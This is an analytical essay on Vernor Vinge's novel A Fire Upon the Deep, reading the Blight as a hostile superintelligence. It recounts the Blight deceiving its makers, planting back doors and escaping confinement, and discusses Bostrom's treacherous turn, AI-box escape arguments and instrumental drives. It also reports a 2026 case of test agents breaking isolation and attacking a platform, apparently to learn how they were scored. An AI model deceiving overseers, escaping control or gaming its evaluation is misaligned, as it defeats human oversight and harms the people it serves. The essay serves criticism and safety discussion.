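# Vernor Vinge's A Fire Upon the Deep (1992): the Blight as hostile superintelligence

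## The novel, its divided galaxy and its superintelligent Powers

*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is a science fiction novel by Vernor Vinge, an American writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University. It is set in a Milky Way where the laws of physics change with distance from the centre and limit how intelligent a mind can become. Almost nothing can think near the core. Superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, live at the outer edge. A vast number of ordinary civilisations live in between, and they trade, quarrel and gossip over the Net, a message network much like Usenet, the discussion system of the early internet. In the opening pages, a human expedition to the outer edge wakes a hostile superintelligence called the Blight, and the rest of the book follows the attempt to stop it.

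Vinge (1944–2024) is at least as well known for his idea of the singularity as for his fiction. He used the term for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to humans, first doing so on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. In Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, an interview from around 2011, he explained the idea by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. He said that if a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, Twain would understand it after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish never would, however much was explained to it. People could understand the surprising consequences of earlier inventions afterwards, but Vinge thought that making something smarter than humans would put humans in the goldfish's position.

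### Publication and standing

Tor published the novel in April 1992. It shared the 1993 Hugo Award for Best Novel, the genre's best-known fan-voted prize, with Connie Willis's *Doomsday Book*. The Hugo Awards' *1993 Hugo Awards* lists the three books that lost to the pair, Kim Stanley Robinson's *Red Mars* among them. It was a finalist for the Nebula, the American science fiction writers' own award, according to SFWA's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the readers' poll of the trade magazine *Locus* it came fourth among science fiction novels, behind *Doomsday Book*, *Red Mars* and Dan Simmons's *The Hollow Man*. (Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* came tenth, by the list in Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1993*.)

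The critic John Clute reviewed the book when it came out and reread it in 2019 for a new edition. In *Introduction*, Clute (2020) thinks it may be better now than it was then. Many writers were rebuilding space opera around 1990, but in his view only Vinge produced "a galactic architecture truly fit for stories to be told within". The Tines, doglike aliens who think in packs, struck him as a bit artificial in 1992 but as the freest people in the book when he reread it. He remembers first reading about the expedition's meddling in the opening with some exhilaration, but by 2020 he felt closer to resignation. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* also praises the book's craft and describes its implications as chilling.

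There is also an annotated edition with Vinge's working notes. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a 2003 Slashdot review, Robotech Master traced the notes to a CD-ROM of the 1993 Hugo and Nebula nominees and said they were later included in a separate e-book. The computer scientist John Regehr, in *A Fire Upon The Deep* (2011), estimated that there were about 1,500 notes and found roughly a tenth of them interesting. Many of the others concern abandoned drafts or instructions to the typesetter. The interesting ones persuaded him that Vinge had worked very hard to keep the story consistent and physically plausible. Vinge continued to write such notes, and told Publishers Weekly in 2011 that he did nearly all his plotting and analysis as commentary inside the manuscript file.

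### Why the galaxy has zones

In 1993 Vinge wrote that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He believed this forecast, and it made his job harder. In the *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (2009), he told McCauley that the forecast was still on track, and that he would be surprised to see the singularity before 2005 or after 2030.

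Vinge liked hard science fiction, which tries to respect real science, and he also liked stories on an enormous scale. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said the two tastes had come into conflict. Interstellar empires had come to seem to him like something that would happen after the human era, and neither he nor his readers were post-human. An honest extrapolation would reach the singularity long before it reached the empires, and after that the story would have no characters a reader could understand.

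Vinge knew of other ways around the problem. A big enough disaster can knock civilisation back to a level that a novelist can describe. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), his characters sit out the singularity in a stasis field, where time stops, and emerge on an Earth that the rest of humanity has left. The zones let him have empires and superintelligences at the same time. He described them to Blaschke as "a very tunable restriction on progress", and told Lightspeed more bluntly that they rest on a "magical assumption" that superhuman intelligence is impossible in certain parts of the galaxy.

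Having made that assumption, he added a region where superhuman minds are still impossible but faster-than-light ships work. This let him fit several kinds of science fiction into one universe at the same time, when they would otherwise have had to follow one another as technology improved. A traveller heading from Earth away from the core passes through these stages in order, from slow starships to fast ones to the singularity. The novelist Jo Walton, in *A Finite Future* (2011), thinks the singularity is "completely kooky" but loves the result anyway. She compares Vinge's self-imposed constraint to the demands of verse form, which pushed Frost and Keats into some of their best lines.

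The idea of a region of space that makes everyone stupid predates Vinge. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), the solar system drifts out of a field that has long hampered electrical and chemical processes, including those in brains. Clute sees Vinge's zones as turning that escape into geography: Anderson's Earth crosses the boundary by accident, whereas Vinge mapped the boundaries and let ships cross them in both directions. Vinge first tried the idea in "The Blabber", a 1988 story about a human colony just inside the slow part of the galaxy and the visitors who come to trade advanced technology for human cultural artefacts. The story is set after the novel. Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again*, recalls finding a joy in "The Blabber" that he had not found in Vinge's earlier work.

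### The four zones

The characters call the regions the Zones of Thought. The Zones roughly follow the distribution of mass in the galaxy and have existed as far back as records go, though their borders may have moved inward a little.

| Zone | Where it lies | Minds | Machines | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | Around the galactic core | Below human level; visitors lose their wits | Even simple automation fails | Slower than light, with a crew that soon cannot run the ship |
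| Slow Zone | Further out; contains Earth | Human level | Ordinary computers, no true AI | Slower than light; good trading ships reach almost a third of light speed |
| Beyond | Stars about four-fifths of the way out, plus space well above and below the disc | Human level | True AI, antigravity, everything better the further out it runs | Faster than light, for ships and messages |
| Transcend | Mostly over 40,000 light-years from the centre | Superintelligent | Devices that outthink anyone further in | Faster than light |

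In Vinge's novel, anyone who wants to build a truly superhuman mind has to go to the Transcend, as Ravna Bergsndot, the human librarian through whose eyes readers see much of the story, makes clear. Summaries often blur this line between the last two rows. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, for example, allows superhuman AI in the Beyond. Ravna is also clear that people from the Slow Zone are potentially as bright as people from the Beyond but have worse tools.

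Technology in the Beyond improves gradually with distance outward. Direct brain-computer links work badly in the middle region, but visitors from further out keep wearing theirs because they can't bear to take them off. Factories near the outer edge are close to sentient. Their products are the most valuable goods in the Beyond because some of them still work further in, where nobody could make them.

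An advanced machine keeps working for a while as its owner carries it inward, but its performance declines. A ship's drive is the clearest example. Ships cross the Beyond in tiny jumps, and a computer has to calculate each one. matt.sh's *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep* reproduces a passage in which the heroes' damaged ship sets off at almost fifty light-years per hour and slows as it descends, because each calculation takes longer than the last. By the middle of the Beyond it is making ten jumps a second of a thousandth of a light-year each, or a little over thirty light-years per hour. At the very bottom, according to Vinge, starships manage one light-year per day, more than seven hundred times slower. Other equipment breaks. Antigravity fabric may become useless within a year, and a refugee ship that has fled from the Transcend to the bottom of the Beyond arrives with its antigravity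 dead and its control systems failing.

Further in, people lose intelligence as well as computers. Pham Nuwen, a spacefarer from the Slow Zone, remembers joining a fleet of twenty ships that went looking for advanced civilisations near the galactic core. This was the wrong direction, but nobody on board could have known. The ships fell silent one after another, sometimes with evidence of a computer failure and sometimes of gross incompetence. The survivors noticed the pattern and blamed a faulty component. The Depths had left them without the intelligence to work out what was happening. Pham thinks that by the end they were "staggering around at about IQ 60", and that he probably died because he fiddled with the life support.

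### The Powers

A Power is a superintelligent being of the Transcend. Most Powers start out as civilisations. In Vinge's galaxy, whoever has the better computers wins almost any economic or military contest, and computers get better further out, so ambitious races keep moving outward. In the Transcend, they can build machines smarter than themselves. Almost every race eventually tries this, and most become Powers. The others may become a Power's prey, or die because the change comes too fast for the people who started it. Universities in the Beyond teach Applied Theology, much of which is about how to work near the Transcend and survive.

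In the novel, a race that becomes a Power has been through a singularity, and it then mostly drops out of the story, much as Vinge's theory says it should. Regehr writes that the singularity plays no role in the novel, but this is true only in the sense that the book never follows a civilisation through one.

Vinge gives Powers a normal "lifespan" of about ten years, which measures how long anyone in the Beyond keeps hearing from them. Few remain communicative for more than five or ten years, and one that has been in touch for eleven is nicknamed Old One. Nobody knows whether the silent ones have died, lost interest or grown into something else. Ravna guesses that intelligence speeds up change. A species at the human level takes a few thousand years to reach the limits of its zone, so a mind that changes far faster might move past any given stage within a decade, including the stage in which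 it communicates with the Beyond.

While they last, Powers mostly leave everyone else alone. Ravna asks Pham how long a fish would have to study to understand human motivation, and says it's a poor analogy but the only safe one. People may be cruel to animals, be kind to them or wipe them out, and Powers treat lesser beings in at least as many ways. But nearly all Powers have better things to do than exterminate "cockroaches in the wild". An openly malevolent Power, which the Net's users class as a perversion, appears about once a century.

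After the Blight appears, Old One takes a mild interest in humans. It buys capacity on Relay, a communications hub in the middle of the Beyond, until at one point it is using more than sixty percent of the whole operation. It also secretly alters Relay's records and assembles a living man, Pham, from frozen body parts found in a wreck, possibly with invented memories. Old One itself never leaves the Transcend, but with full bandwidth it perceives and acts through Pham, who acts on his own when bandwidth is ordinary. When Relay's managers find out and come close to threatening violence, Old One seems amused and backs off.

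By Vinge's own definition, nobody on our side of the singularity can describe what lies past it, yet a novel about Powers has to describe them somehow. The book opens by admitting the difficulty: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." Vinge mostly shows the Powers indirectly, through what his human characters learn from textbooks, rumours and billing disputes. For a few pages at the start he does describe a superintelligent mind from the inside, that of the newborn Blight, using human words for its feelings but qualifying them. He puts a question mark after "emotions", and a mood that a person might call triumph is really closer to hunger. As the Blight grows, each second becomes as long for it as all the time before.

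Two parts of this setup exist because the plot needs them. The first is the hard limit that location puts on intelligence. Vinge told McCauley that the zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible", and known physics has nothing like them. In the book, Ravna thinks that human-level minds would probably not exist without them. The second is that Powers gain little by expanding inward. This follows partly from the limit, since a Power that moved its whole mind into the Beyond would stop being a Power. But the Beyond still has raw materials and whole populations to put to work, and Old One's dealings with Relay suggest that a Power can act there remotely whenever it wants to. So Vinge has to stipulate separately that Powers hardly ever want to, and that the malevolent exceptions normally last only about ten years. The Blight does want to act in the Beyond, and it has already lasted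 five billion years longer than that.

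## How the expedition wakes the Blight

The people who wake the Blight are "archaeologist programmers" (Vinge, 1992) from Straumli Realm, a human civilisation in the Beyond. They have found an abandoned archive deep under a moonlike planet just inside the Transcend. They move there with their families, open schools and call the settlement the High Lab. They plan to stay "a year or five", work out where and when the archive came from, learn a secret or two that will make their home rich, and then sell the location.

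The expedition's members know the archive could be dangerous. They joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb (Vinge's working title for the prologue), and there are stories of other races that came to harm through similar attempts. As a precaution, they will study the archive only with their own automation, which they trust as "clean and benign". The archive looks to them like an inert library with no working machinery. The only superintelligence they plan against is an outside Power, which might seize the find, so they are wary of linking the archive to the wider network.

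In the notes he kept inside his manuscript, Vinge worried about seeming to disparage the pursuit of wealth, and he toned down that part of the passage, which isn't really about greed. When an early reader wanted to change "recipes" to "instructions", Vinge wrote "NO" in capitals. He gave no reason, but "recipes" suits the team's position, since they can follow the steps without understanding them, as a cook can without knowing any chemistry.

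### From library to Power

The archive is easy to use, with layers of translation keys that lead the team from one part to the next. The team follows its recipes to build data structures and then a local network, which is faster than anything at home "but surely safe". They then add nodes and modify them according to further recipes. Each step works and looks much like the one before.

After about a year, the computers the humans brought are only front ends to the devices built from the recipes. The team's main precaution has lapsed without anyone deciding to drop it, because their own clean automation now displays whatever those devices send it. The network has become superintelligent, "almost without the humans realizing".

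By this time nobody has resupplied the High Lab for six months, and only an armed frigate and an empty container ship stand on the landing field. The team is isolated because the archive suggested early on that they cut contact as a safety precaution. Vinge describes this suggestion as "a ruse to enable the Trap". The ruse works because quarantine would protect everyone at home if the archive really did contain something infectious. But it also leaves the team with no independent way to check what their machines tell them, and the new mind feeds them lies on every camera and in every message from home. Later in the novel, Ravna and a trader explain to Pham that hostile programs in the Transcend can fool their makers in this way, by corrupting the data the makers rely on.

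The Blight doesn't need to hide for long. It is barely three days old when the novel introduces it, and a few days later it is less than an hour from what the narrator calls its "great flowering", when it can spread safely between the stars. Some of the staff suspect something. Two of them, Sjana and Arne Olsndot, meet in an airless tunnel and talk with their helmets touching, though even the dust at their feet may be reporting on them. Their daughter Johanna later remembers "quietly scary things" towards the end, including people who were not quite the same.

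### The escape

Two programs are plotting as well. They are copies of Sjana and Arne, among the "ego-level programs" the archaeologists started a few weeks earlier, and they now hide in the network and think of themselves as wildlife. They can't understand why the Blight hasn't found them. Since it keeps missing things it ought to see, they conclude that the archive must have held something else too, perhaps an antidote. This is the Countermeasure, the Blight's ancient enemy. The copies then work out a deception, and Vinge leaves the reader to guess most of it.

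The humans put their children into coldsleep aboard the freighter, list this in their planning software as preparations for departure, and refit the frigate. The Blight sees through all of it and is amused. It isn't quite ready, and the humans are still of some use, so it lets them carry on. Both ships then take off with almost half the settlement on board. The Blight has already noticed that something is missing from the recipes. To make sure, it searches the humans' old databases and finds an inventory entry for a single quantum data container, loaded onto the frigate a hundred hours before. It abandons its schedule, finishes growing within seconds and has no more need for the people still in the Lab.

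The frigate needs three more seconds before it can make its first faster-than-light jump. The Blight's only weapon is a communications laser, which can't melt steel at that range. It aims the laser at the ship's receiver but gets no reply, because the crew know what communication would bring. They have also shut down most of the ship's sensors and are flying nearly blind. The Blight moves the laser over the hull until it finds a sensor that reports critical faults in the drive. These reports can't be ignored if the ship is to jump. The sensor triggers an interrupt, a signal that makes a computer stop what it is doing and run a particular piece of code. That code contains a back door, which the Blight installed when it took over the Lab's equipment on the ground.

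The Blight gets aboard with milliseconds to spare and starts shutting everything down, but the drive is already mechanically committed to the jump. Without software to control it, the attempt destroys the ship. The freighter, two hundred thousand kilometres away, jumps and disappears, which the Blight barely notices.

The Blight has attacked the wrong ship, as Vinge reveals in the next chapter. That chapter is set aboard the freighter, where the Olsndots and their own two children are travelling with 309 other children and a patch of something like grey fungus growing out of the hull. "We made a monster, and ran," says Arne. Sjana replies that somehow they are carrying the answer to it. In Vinge's notes, the Blight later realises that it "had been gulled". Vinge deliberately kept it ignorant at this stage so that it would be less prepared to hunt at the bottom of the Beyond.

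Regehr considers computer security the most important subject in this book. He argues that Vinge's picture of the future of computer security would make a better legacy than the singularity, since whole civilisations in the novel die, or suffer worse, because of bad network security. He has remembered the attack on the frigate since his first reading, and he concludes that "all bets are off when Satan is putting back doors" in critical control code.

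The details support him. The crew close every input they can, roughly as a security engineer would advise. One input has to stay open, and the code behind it was compromised before takeoff because they prepared the ship at a base the Blight already controlled. A human attacker with the same access could have planted the same back door. Superintelligence adds speed, which the Blight needs to find the one useful sensor among thousands in under three seconds. Vinge seems to have worried that the scene worked too well, since he noted that readers might find it inconsistent with the Blight's fleet later failing to take over the heroes' ship.

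### Can slow minds hold a fast one?

The prologue dramatises several claims about superintelligence, and a reader can accept one without the others. Of these, Vinge later argued in his own voice for the claim about confinement. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), from March 1993, less than a year after the novel came out, includes a response to the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. Drexler thought that people could keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or built-in rules, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge wrote that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner is about five minutes for the masters. Vinge argued that, given some years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful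 advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

The ratio in the novel is far steeper. In its final rush the Blight changes more in five or ten seconds than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years. On that scale, the frigate's last three seconds equal at least three thousand years. The Blight still fails to capture the ship, because no amount of thinking can reverse a mechanical process that has already started. Afterwards it has to wait minutes and hours for its machines to build things, which feels to it like an extremely long time.

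Vinge also doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach a human insight. He used the example to separate "weak" superhumanity, which is merely fast, from a "strong" kind that is better in ways that are hard to describe. The dog example is a problem for his house example too, because a fast prisoner gets out only if there is some advice that the masters will accept and that will open the door. That seems likely when the masters want advice, and nobody would build such a machine in order to ignore it. The argument is much weaker against people who are willing to leave the machine alone, though they would get nothing out of it.

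Vinge thought that any built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly worse than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. The prologue doesn't illustrate this argument, because the High Lab has no rival and nobody there believes they are holding a prisoner.

People who search for alien signals face something closer to the High Lab's situation. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) asked whether anyone could make a message from aliens safe to read. People can print a simple picture and study it on paper, where only its meaning can hurt them. Anything much more complex needs a computer. A compressed message would come with a decompression program that somebody has to run. Even TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset their papers, is a full programming language that could carry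 a virus.

Earlier work had proposed examining messages on quarantined machines. Hippke and Learned imagine a strict version of this quarantine, using a computer on the Moon with remote-controlled fusion bombs beside it. According to the message, it comes from friends and contains a galactic library in the form of an AI. The AI offers a cure for cancer in exchange for ten percent more computing capacity. The cure might consist of blueprints for nanobots that nobody understands, and one of the guards might have a dying daughter. The news leaks, and some people begin to want the AI released.

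They argue from this that if the AI has any chance of escaping in a given period, it will escape eventually. If the chance is *p* each year, the probability that it is still in the box after *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero. When *p* is one percent, that probability is 37 percent after a century and 5 percent after three centuries. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the keepers run the machine forever and never get better at guarding it. They could instead ask it a few questions and then set off the bombs, though they might not do so if it was offering a cure for cancer.

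Hippke and Learned say that anyone averse to risk would have to destroy such a message, but they "strongly encourage" reading it because they judge the risk to be very small and the possible benefit very large. The archaeologists of the High Lab made much the same bet, but they went further and built what the message described.

### Good behaviour from a weak system

For a year the archive gives the team no reason to distrust it. Nick Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014) why such a record might mean very little. In his story, years of experience with driverless trucks and military drones have convinced everyone that smarter machines are safer. Researchers then test a promising new AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, where it becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter. They let it out, and it kills them. In what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while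 it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and starts remaking the world according to its own values.

A test is informative only if a safe system and a hostile one would give different results. A hostile system that understands its situation will behave well until it can win, so both kinds pass, and passing hardly changes the odds that a system is safe.

The Blight's last few days at the High Lab fit the pattern of a treacherous turn well. It keeps the camera feeds reassuring, plays along with the humans' feeble lies and waits to grow strong, though it moves early because of the inventory entry. The year before that is closer to a booby trap. The archive had no mind yet, so testing its character could not have helped. It held only helpful translation keys and some advice about quarantine, which had been in storage for five billion years.

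Bostrom also describes versions that need no ancient enemy. An AI might malfunction deliberately so that the engineers who examine it draw a reassuring conclusion and put more trust in the next model, which will have similar goals. An AI might also begin with no plan. If its goal is to make its sponsor happy, it gives good answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. This last version applies to real systems more easily than the Blight does, because it requires only a badly specified goal and growing ability.

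The argument doesn't apply to a system too weak to plan a deception. Such a system can't be faking, so its good behaviour is some evidence of how it works at that stage. But it is hard to know when that stage has ended. At the High Lab it ended within days, and the people who might have noticed were looking at screens that the Blight controlled.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, assembled from stories he wrote between 1998 and 2003, has a more domestic example of an AI manipulating people. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story*, Stross explained that the narrator, Aineko, is an AI that looks like a cat because it has worked out that humans are easier to manipulate if it resembles a toy or a pet. He added that Aineko is not benevolent.

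### Who wrote the recipe?

Another commenter on the same post used the two novels to contrast two routes to superintelligence. In *Accelerando*, people take planets apart to build swarms of tiny computers around the sun, and superintelligence comes from the added computing power. In Vinge's novel "it's some kind of algorithm which makes the difference", and once it runs nobody can stop it. If Vinge's version were the realistic one, a small team in a remote place could create a superintelligence by accident, and nobody would see a warning sign like the dismantling of Mercury.

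A reply in the thread objected that the Blight also needs computing power, because it can start only in the Transcend, where far more computation is physically possible. The first commenter partly conceded this. The prologue supports the objection more strongly than either commenter mentioned, since the recipes include designs for new devices, and the team's own computers could never have held what ran on those devices. So the archive supplies the algorithm and the hardware plans, the Transcend lets the hardware work, and the humans build it. The first commenter was still right about scale, since the whole project fits inside one settlement and takes about a year.

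A more serious difference is that the High Lab runs a program that somebody else finished long ago, whereas today's AI developers train their own systems. They choose the data and the training methods, and they can test intermediate versions and start again. Their material doesn't contain a purpose that someone hid in it five billion years ago, as the High Lab's does. On this view, the novel is a sound warning against running unfamiliar software but has little to do with making AI.

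Developers can build an AI system without understanding it. They set up the training, but it produces a vast collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand and nobody can read like a normal program. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that AI's makers still admit this, and admit that they can't fully control their systems as a result. Like Vinge's archaeologists, they follow a procedure that works, get a more capable machine each time, and have to judge it mostly by what it does.

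This reply defends only part of the analogy. It explains how people could lose control of a system they had trained themselves, but not why the system would be hostile. In the novel, the hostility is already in the recipe, so anyone who expects a trained system to be hostile needs a separate argument, such as Bostrom's about badly specified goals.

In a real case from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The isolation failed, much as Vinge would have predicted, but the agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how their test was scored.

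## How the Blight spreads and what it costs to stop it

Straumli Realm, the civilisation whose expedition woke the Blight by accident, is the first to fall. Vinge's *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* describes an early draft in which Straum was an empire that released the Blight on purpose, in a desperate effort to avoid losing a war. He dropped that idea along with most of the plot around it.

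The Blight then spreads through the network. matt.sh reproduces a warning on the Net about Arbitration Arts, a site in the High Beyond (the outer part of the region) that had been advertising communications services. The Blight broke in with "sapient Net packets", messages intelligent enough to attack whatever computer reads them, and the parts of the site that it captured destroyed the rest. According to the warning, anyone who has received such packets in the last thousand seconds should discard them. If a computer has already processed them, the only remedy is to destroy that computer and everything networked to it, even if this destroys solar systems.

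For the longer term, the warning recommends refusing the High Beyond's message formats, sending everything through the Middle Beyond, and translating it into simple trade languages and back. Translation loses a lot of meaning, but it should also remove anything complex enough to attack the reader. Hippke and Learned used much the same reasoning when they allowed that people could safely print a simple alien picture on paper.

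The Blight also targets people. Straumli Realm, which it now controls, sends out propaganda, including a video that everyone on the Net seems to be arguing about. Nobody outside knows how much is left of the people it has captured. One message suggests that there may be no self-aware minds in its territory, "only billions of teleoperated devices".

The Blight destroys Relay, the communications hub where Ravna works, but its main target is Old One, the superintelligent Power that has been renting Relay's capacity. The Blight is killing Old One in the Transcend at the same time. Old One tells Ravna through Pham that the attack on Relay is "just a deadly diversion" and that it is being eaten alive. Relay's managers don't believe Old One's warnings and are trying to get it off their equipment. Old One had earlier made the same mistake as everyone else when it told Ravna not to worry about the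 Blight, which it thought was close to its maximum size.

### The Skroderiders

Ravna and Pham escape on the *Out of Band II*, a merchant ship owned by Blueshell and Greenstalk, who are Skroderiders. The ancestors of these plantlike creatures sat in the surf, unable to move and barely able to form new memories. Long ago, somebody gave the species skrodes, six-wheeled carts that carry the Riders and store their memories. Riders have since become traders throughout the Beyond.

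The ship stops for repairs at Harmonious Repose, a very old and stagnant civilisation, and Greenstalk wanders off with some local Riders. When she gets back in touch, she sounds delighted with her new friends and invites the others to join them. Pham asks whether she is under duress, but Blueshell, who has lived with her for two hundred years, is sure she isn't. She then guides them towards a hidden mine, which doesn't react when Blueshell rolls past but goes off when Pham tests it.

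Pham concludes that Blueshell is part of the ambush and nearly shoots him. But Blueshell crushes one of the attackers with a heavy object and begs Pham not to kill Greenstalk. Pham's shots stop her without killing her, and she recovers over the following weeks with a simpler skrode.

Pham then works out that an earlier instance of the Blight designed the Riders and their skrodes as its tools billions of years ago, and that the Blight can convert any Rider almost instantly. Ravna is horrified and accepts the theory, but she refuses to publish it because she expects a purge that would kill billions of innocent Riders. Pham wants to get rid of Blueshell and Greenstalk as security risks. Ravna tells him that she has rigged the ship to kill him if he touches them. He backs down, and only later finds out that she was bluffing.

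The Riders have the same kind of back door as the frigate, built into their species. Interviewing or observing them would never have revealed it, because they don't know about it and are honest until the moment of conversion. Pham's fear is reasonable given the evidence he has. But Blueshell stays loyal and later dies saving Jefri, Johanna's younger brother, from a fire. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Fire Upon the Deep* calls this sacrifice the most poignant part of the book.

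### What the Net gets wrong

For at least a month after the first news from Straum, the consensus on the Net is that the Straumers have made a "Class Two perversion", the familiar kind that burns out after about ten years, so the sensible plan is to keep away and wait. Every case on record supports this, but the Blight belongs to a type that last appeared before the records begin.

The worst mistake is the claim by some posters that the Blight spreads through humans and may even have created them for that purpose. Humans did release the Blight, and it speaks through them in the famous video. A group that calls itself the Alliance for the Defense acts on this theory. Its fleet, which includes the butterfly-winged Aprahanti, destroys Sjandra Kei, Ravna's home and the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. Ravna already knows about the massacre when Pham asks her to tell the Net about the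 Riders. Pham's theory is true, unlike the Alliance's, but she has good reason to expect the Net to respond in the same way.

About nine days after the fall of Relay, months before the ambush, a poster called Twirlip of the Mists comes close to the truth in the discussion of the video. Twirlip has a poor and expensive connection to the Net and has seen only an "evocation", a computer's reconstruction of the original. It asks whether humans have six legs, since this would explain a lot, and lists "Hexapodia as the key insight" among its keywords. Strange Horizons mentions that a skrode has six wheels, which makes sense of a message that otherwise looks like nonsense, since humans have two legs.

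Twirlip later suggests that the Zones may be artificial and that the Blight's activities may have provoked a recent disturbance in them, which is also close to the truth. According to matt.sh, Vinge later confirmed that everything Twirlip proposes is true in the novel. Readers can enjoy this on rereading, but it would not have helped anyone on the Net, because Twirlip gets the species wrong and gives no evidence to distinguish its guess from thousands of bad ones.

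Sandor Arbitration Intelligence, a military corporation in the High Beyond, offers a better model of how to reason. It collects messages over routes that share no intermediate points, so it can be fairly confident that nobody altered them on the way, though it admits that the original senders may have been lying or confused. It notices that the Blight has been searching for something. Large fleets have been stealing archives, and the search has killed at least three Powers. The search stops abruptly around the time the *Out of Band II* escapes from Harmonious Repose, and within six hours the Blight is assembling a fleet to chase the ship.

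Sandor then asks why, if the Blight can take over the top of the Beyond permanently, this hasn't happened before. It answers that it has, and that the Blight has a natural enemy. Somebody once defeated the Blight and destroyed every known copy of its recipe, but nobody can be certain of finding every copy on a network that large. They also distributed the defence very widely. A copy could have reached a forgotten archive and stayed dormant because the Blight wasn't active, and the Straumers then woke both the Blight and the defence.

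Sandor calls all this speculation and proposes a test. If the Blight destroys the ship's destination at once, something there can hurt it. If it doesn't, the Blight may be looking for something that would make it more dangerous. The reasoning is sound and mostly right, but it comes too late to help Sjandra Kei, which was destroyed eight days earlier.

### What does the Blight want?

It is hard to find a scene in which the Blight gives up an advantage to be cruel. Some readers think it is a sadist that hurts people even when this wastes its resources, and some passages support them. The Net's definition of a perversion includes malevolence, and Strange Horizons also describes perversions as Powers with malign intent. At the High Lab, the Blight is amused by the humans' attempts to deceive it. But the Net was wrong about what kind of thing the Blight was, and the Blight gives up nothing by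 being amused.

Other passages suggest that the Blight has a natural appetite for absorbing other minds. The newborn Blight's mood is closer to hunger than to triumph, and Old One describes its own death as being eaten. Sandor sees no end to the Blight's expansion and fears "a stable necrosis", in which the Blight is the only mind left in the High Beyond.

The prologue also gives the Blight something like an ambition, which is to regain the dominion it had five billion years ago, "and this time held." It lets the humans live while they are useful, kills Powers during its search, and pursues the one object that has beaten it before. A mind that wanted power and had no feelings about anyone else would do the same. Kara.Reviews takes roughly this view, saying that nobody knows the Blight's ultimate goals but that it clearly doesn't care about humans or other sentient beings. This reading fits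 more of the book than sadism does, though it doesn't explain what the power is for.

Later writers on AI argued that a superintelligence needn't be cruel to be dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special care, it will resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, because both help it win more games. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom split the argument into two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, even calculating the digits of pi. The second is that many different final goals lead an agent to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping its final goal unchanged and gathering resources. An AI that wanted only digits of pi might take apart everything people depend on and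 use the material to build computers.

Old One and most other Powers are indifferent to humans, which should make them dangerous according to Bostrom's argument, yet they do very little harm. The Zones give them less motive to do harm, since a Power that moved into the Beyond would stop being a Power. Powers also change so quickly that their goals may not last ten years, and Bostrom's argument is about agents whose goals stay the same.

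The Blight comes much closer to Bostrom's kind of agent. Sandor sees no evidence of development inside it, and says that in some ways it is "less than a Power". It has stopped growing into something else, so it can pursue one purpose for as long as it exists. It has also found a use for the Beyond, because it can control the inhabitants remotely. In a galaxy without Zones, any Power with a lasting goal might have a reason to take people's planets, and whether it was malicious would matter much less.

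### How the Countermeasure works

The Countermeasure comes from the same archive as the Blight. In the prologue, the Blight examines itself in a panic, realises that "two had been born here" and starts hunting for copies of what it calls the poison. One copy has already left on the freighter, as a greyish growth in the hull. It is a machine from the Transcend, built to work at the bottom of the Beyond, and it has no mind of its own. For most of the story it operates without guidance, and its only effect is to make the Zone boundaries unstable.

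Pham provides the guidance. As Old One died, it forced part of its knowledge and purposes, which Vinge calls godshatter, into him. Pham learns from the godshatter that the freighter carries something that can hurt the Blight, but he also fears becoming less human as it takes over. When he reaches the freighter on Tines World, the growth spreads toward him and pierces his chest. His ordinary personality nearly disappears while he directs the growth.

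The Countermeasure draws energy from the local sun, which goes dark, and uses it to pull the boundary of the Slow Zone back towards the galactic core. Tines World briefly has the physics of the High Beyond or even the Transcend. This lets the Countermeasure do things it couldn't do before, but at first it looks like a disaster because the Blight's fleet can also go faster. The fleet had been about forty-five hours away and is soon within minutes of arriving.

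Pham says that something very far away has heard him. The boundary then surges back outward, far past its old position, and leaves the fleet thirty light-years away with no faster-than-light drive. Crews from Sjandra Kei who survived the massacre have already died destroying every enemy ship that could travel well below light speed. The remaining enemy ships will need about a thousand years to arrive.

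Pham doesn't know how far the surge will go, and guesses between one thousand and ten thousand light-years. He hopes it will reach into the Transcend and entomb the Blight there. Minne (2019), in *A Fire upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge*, says that the surge does so and eliminates every civilisation of the Beyond in its path.

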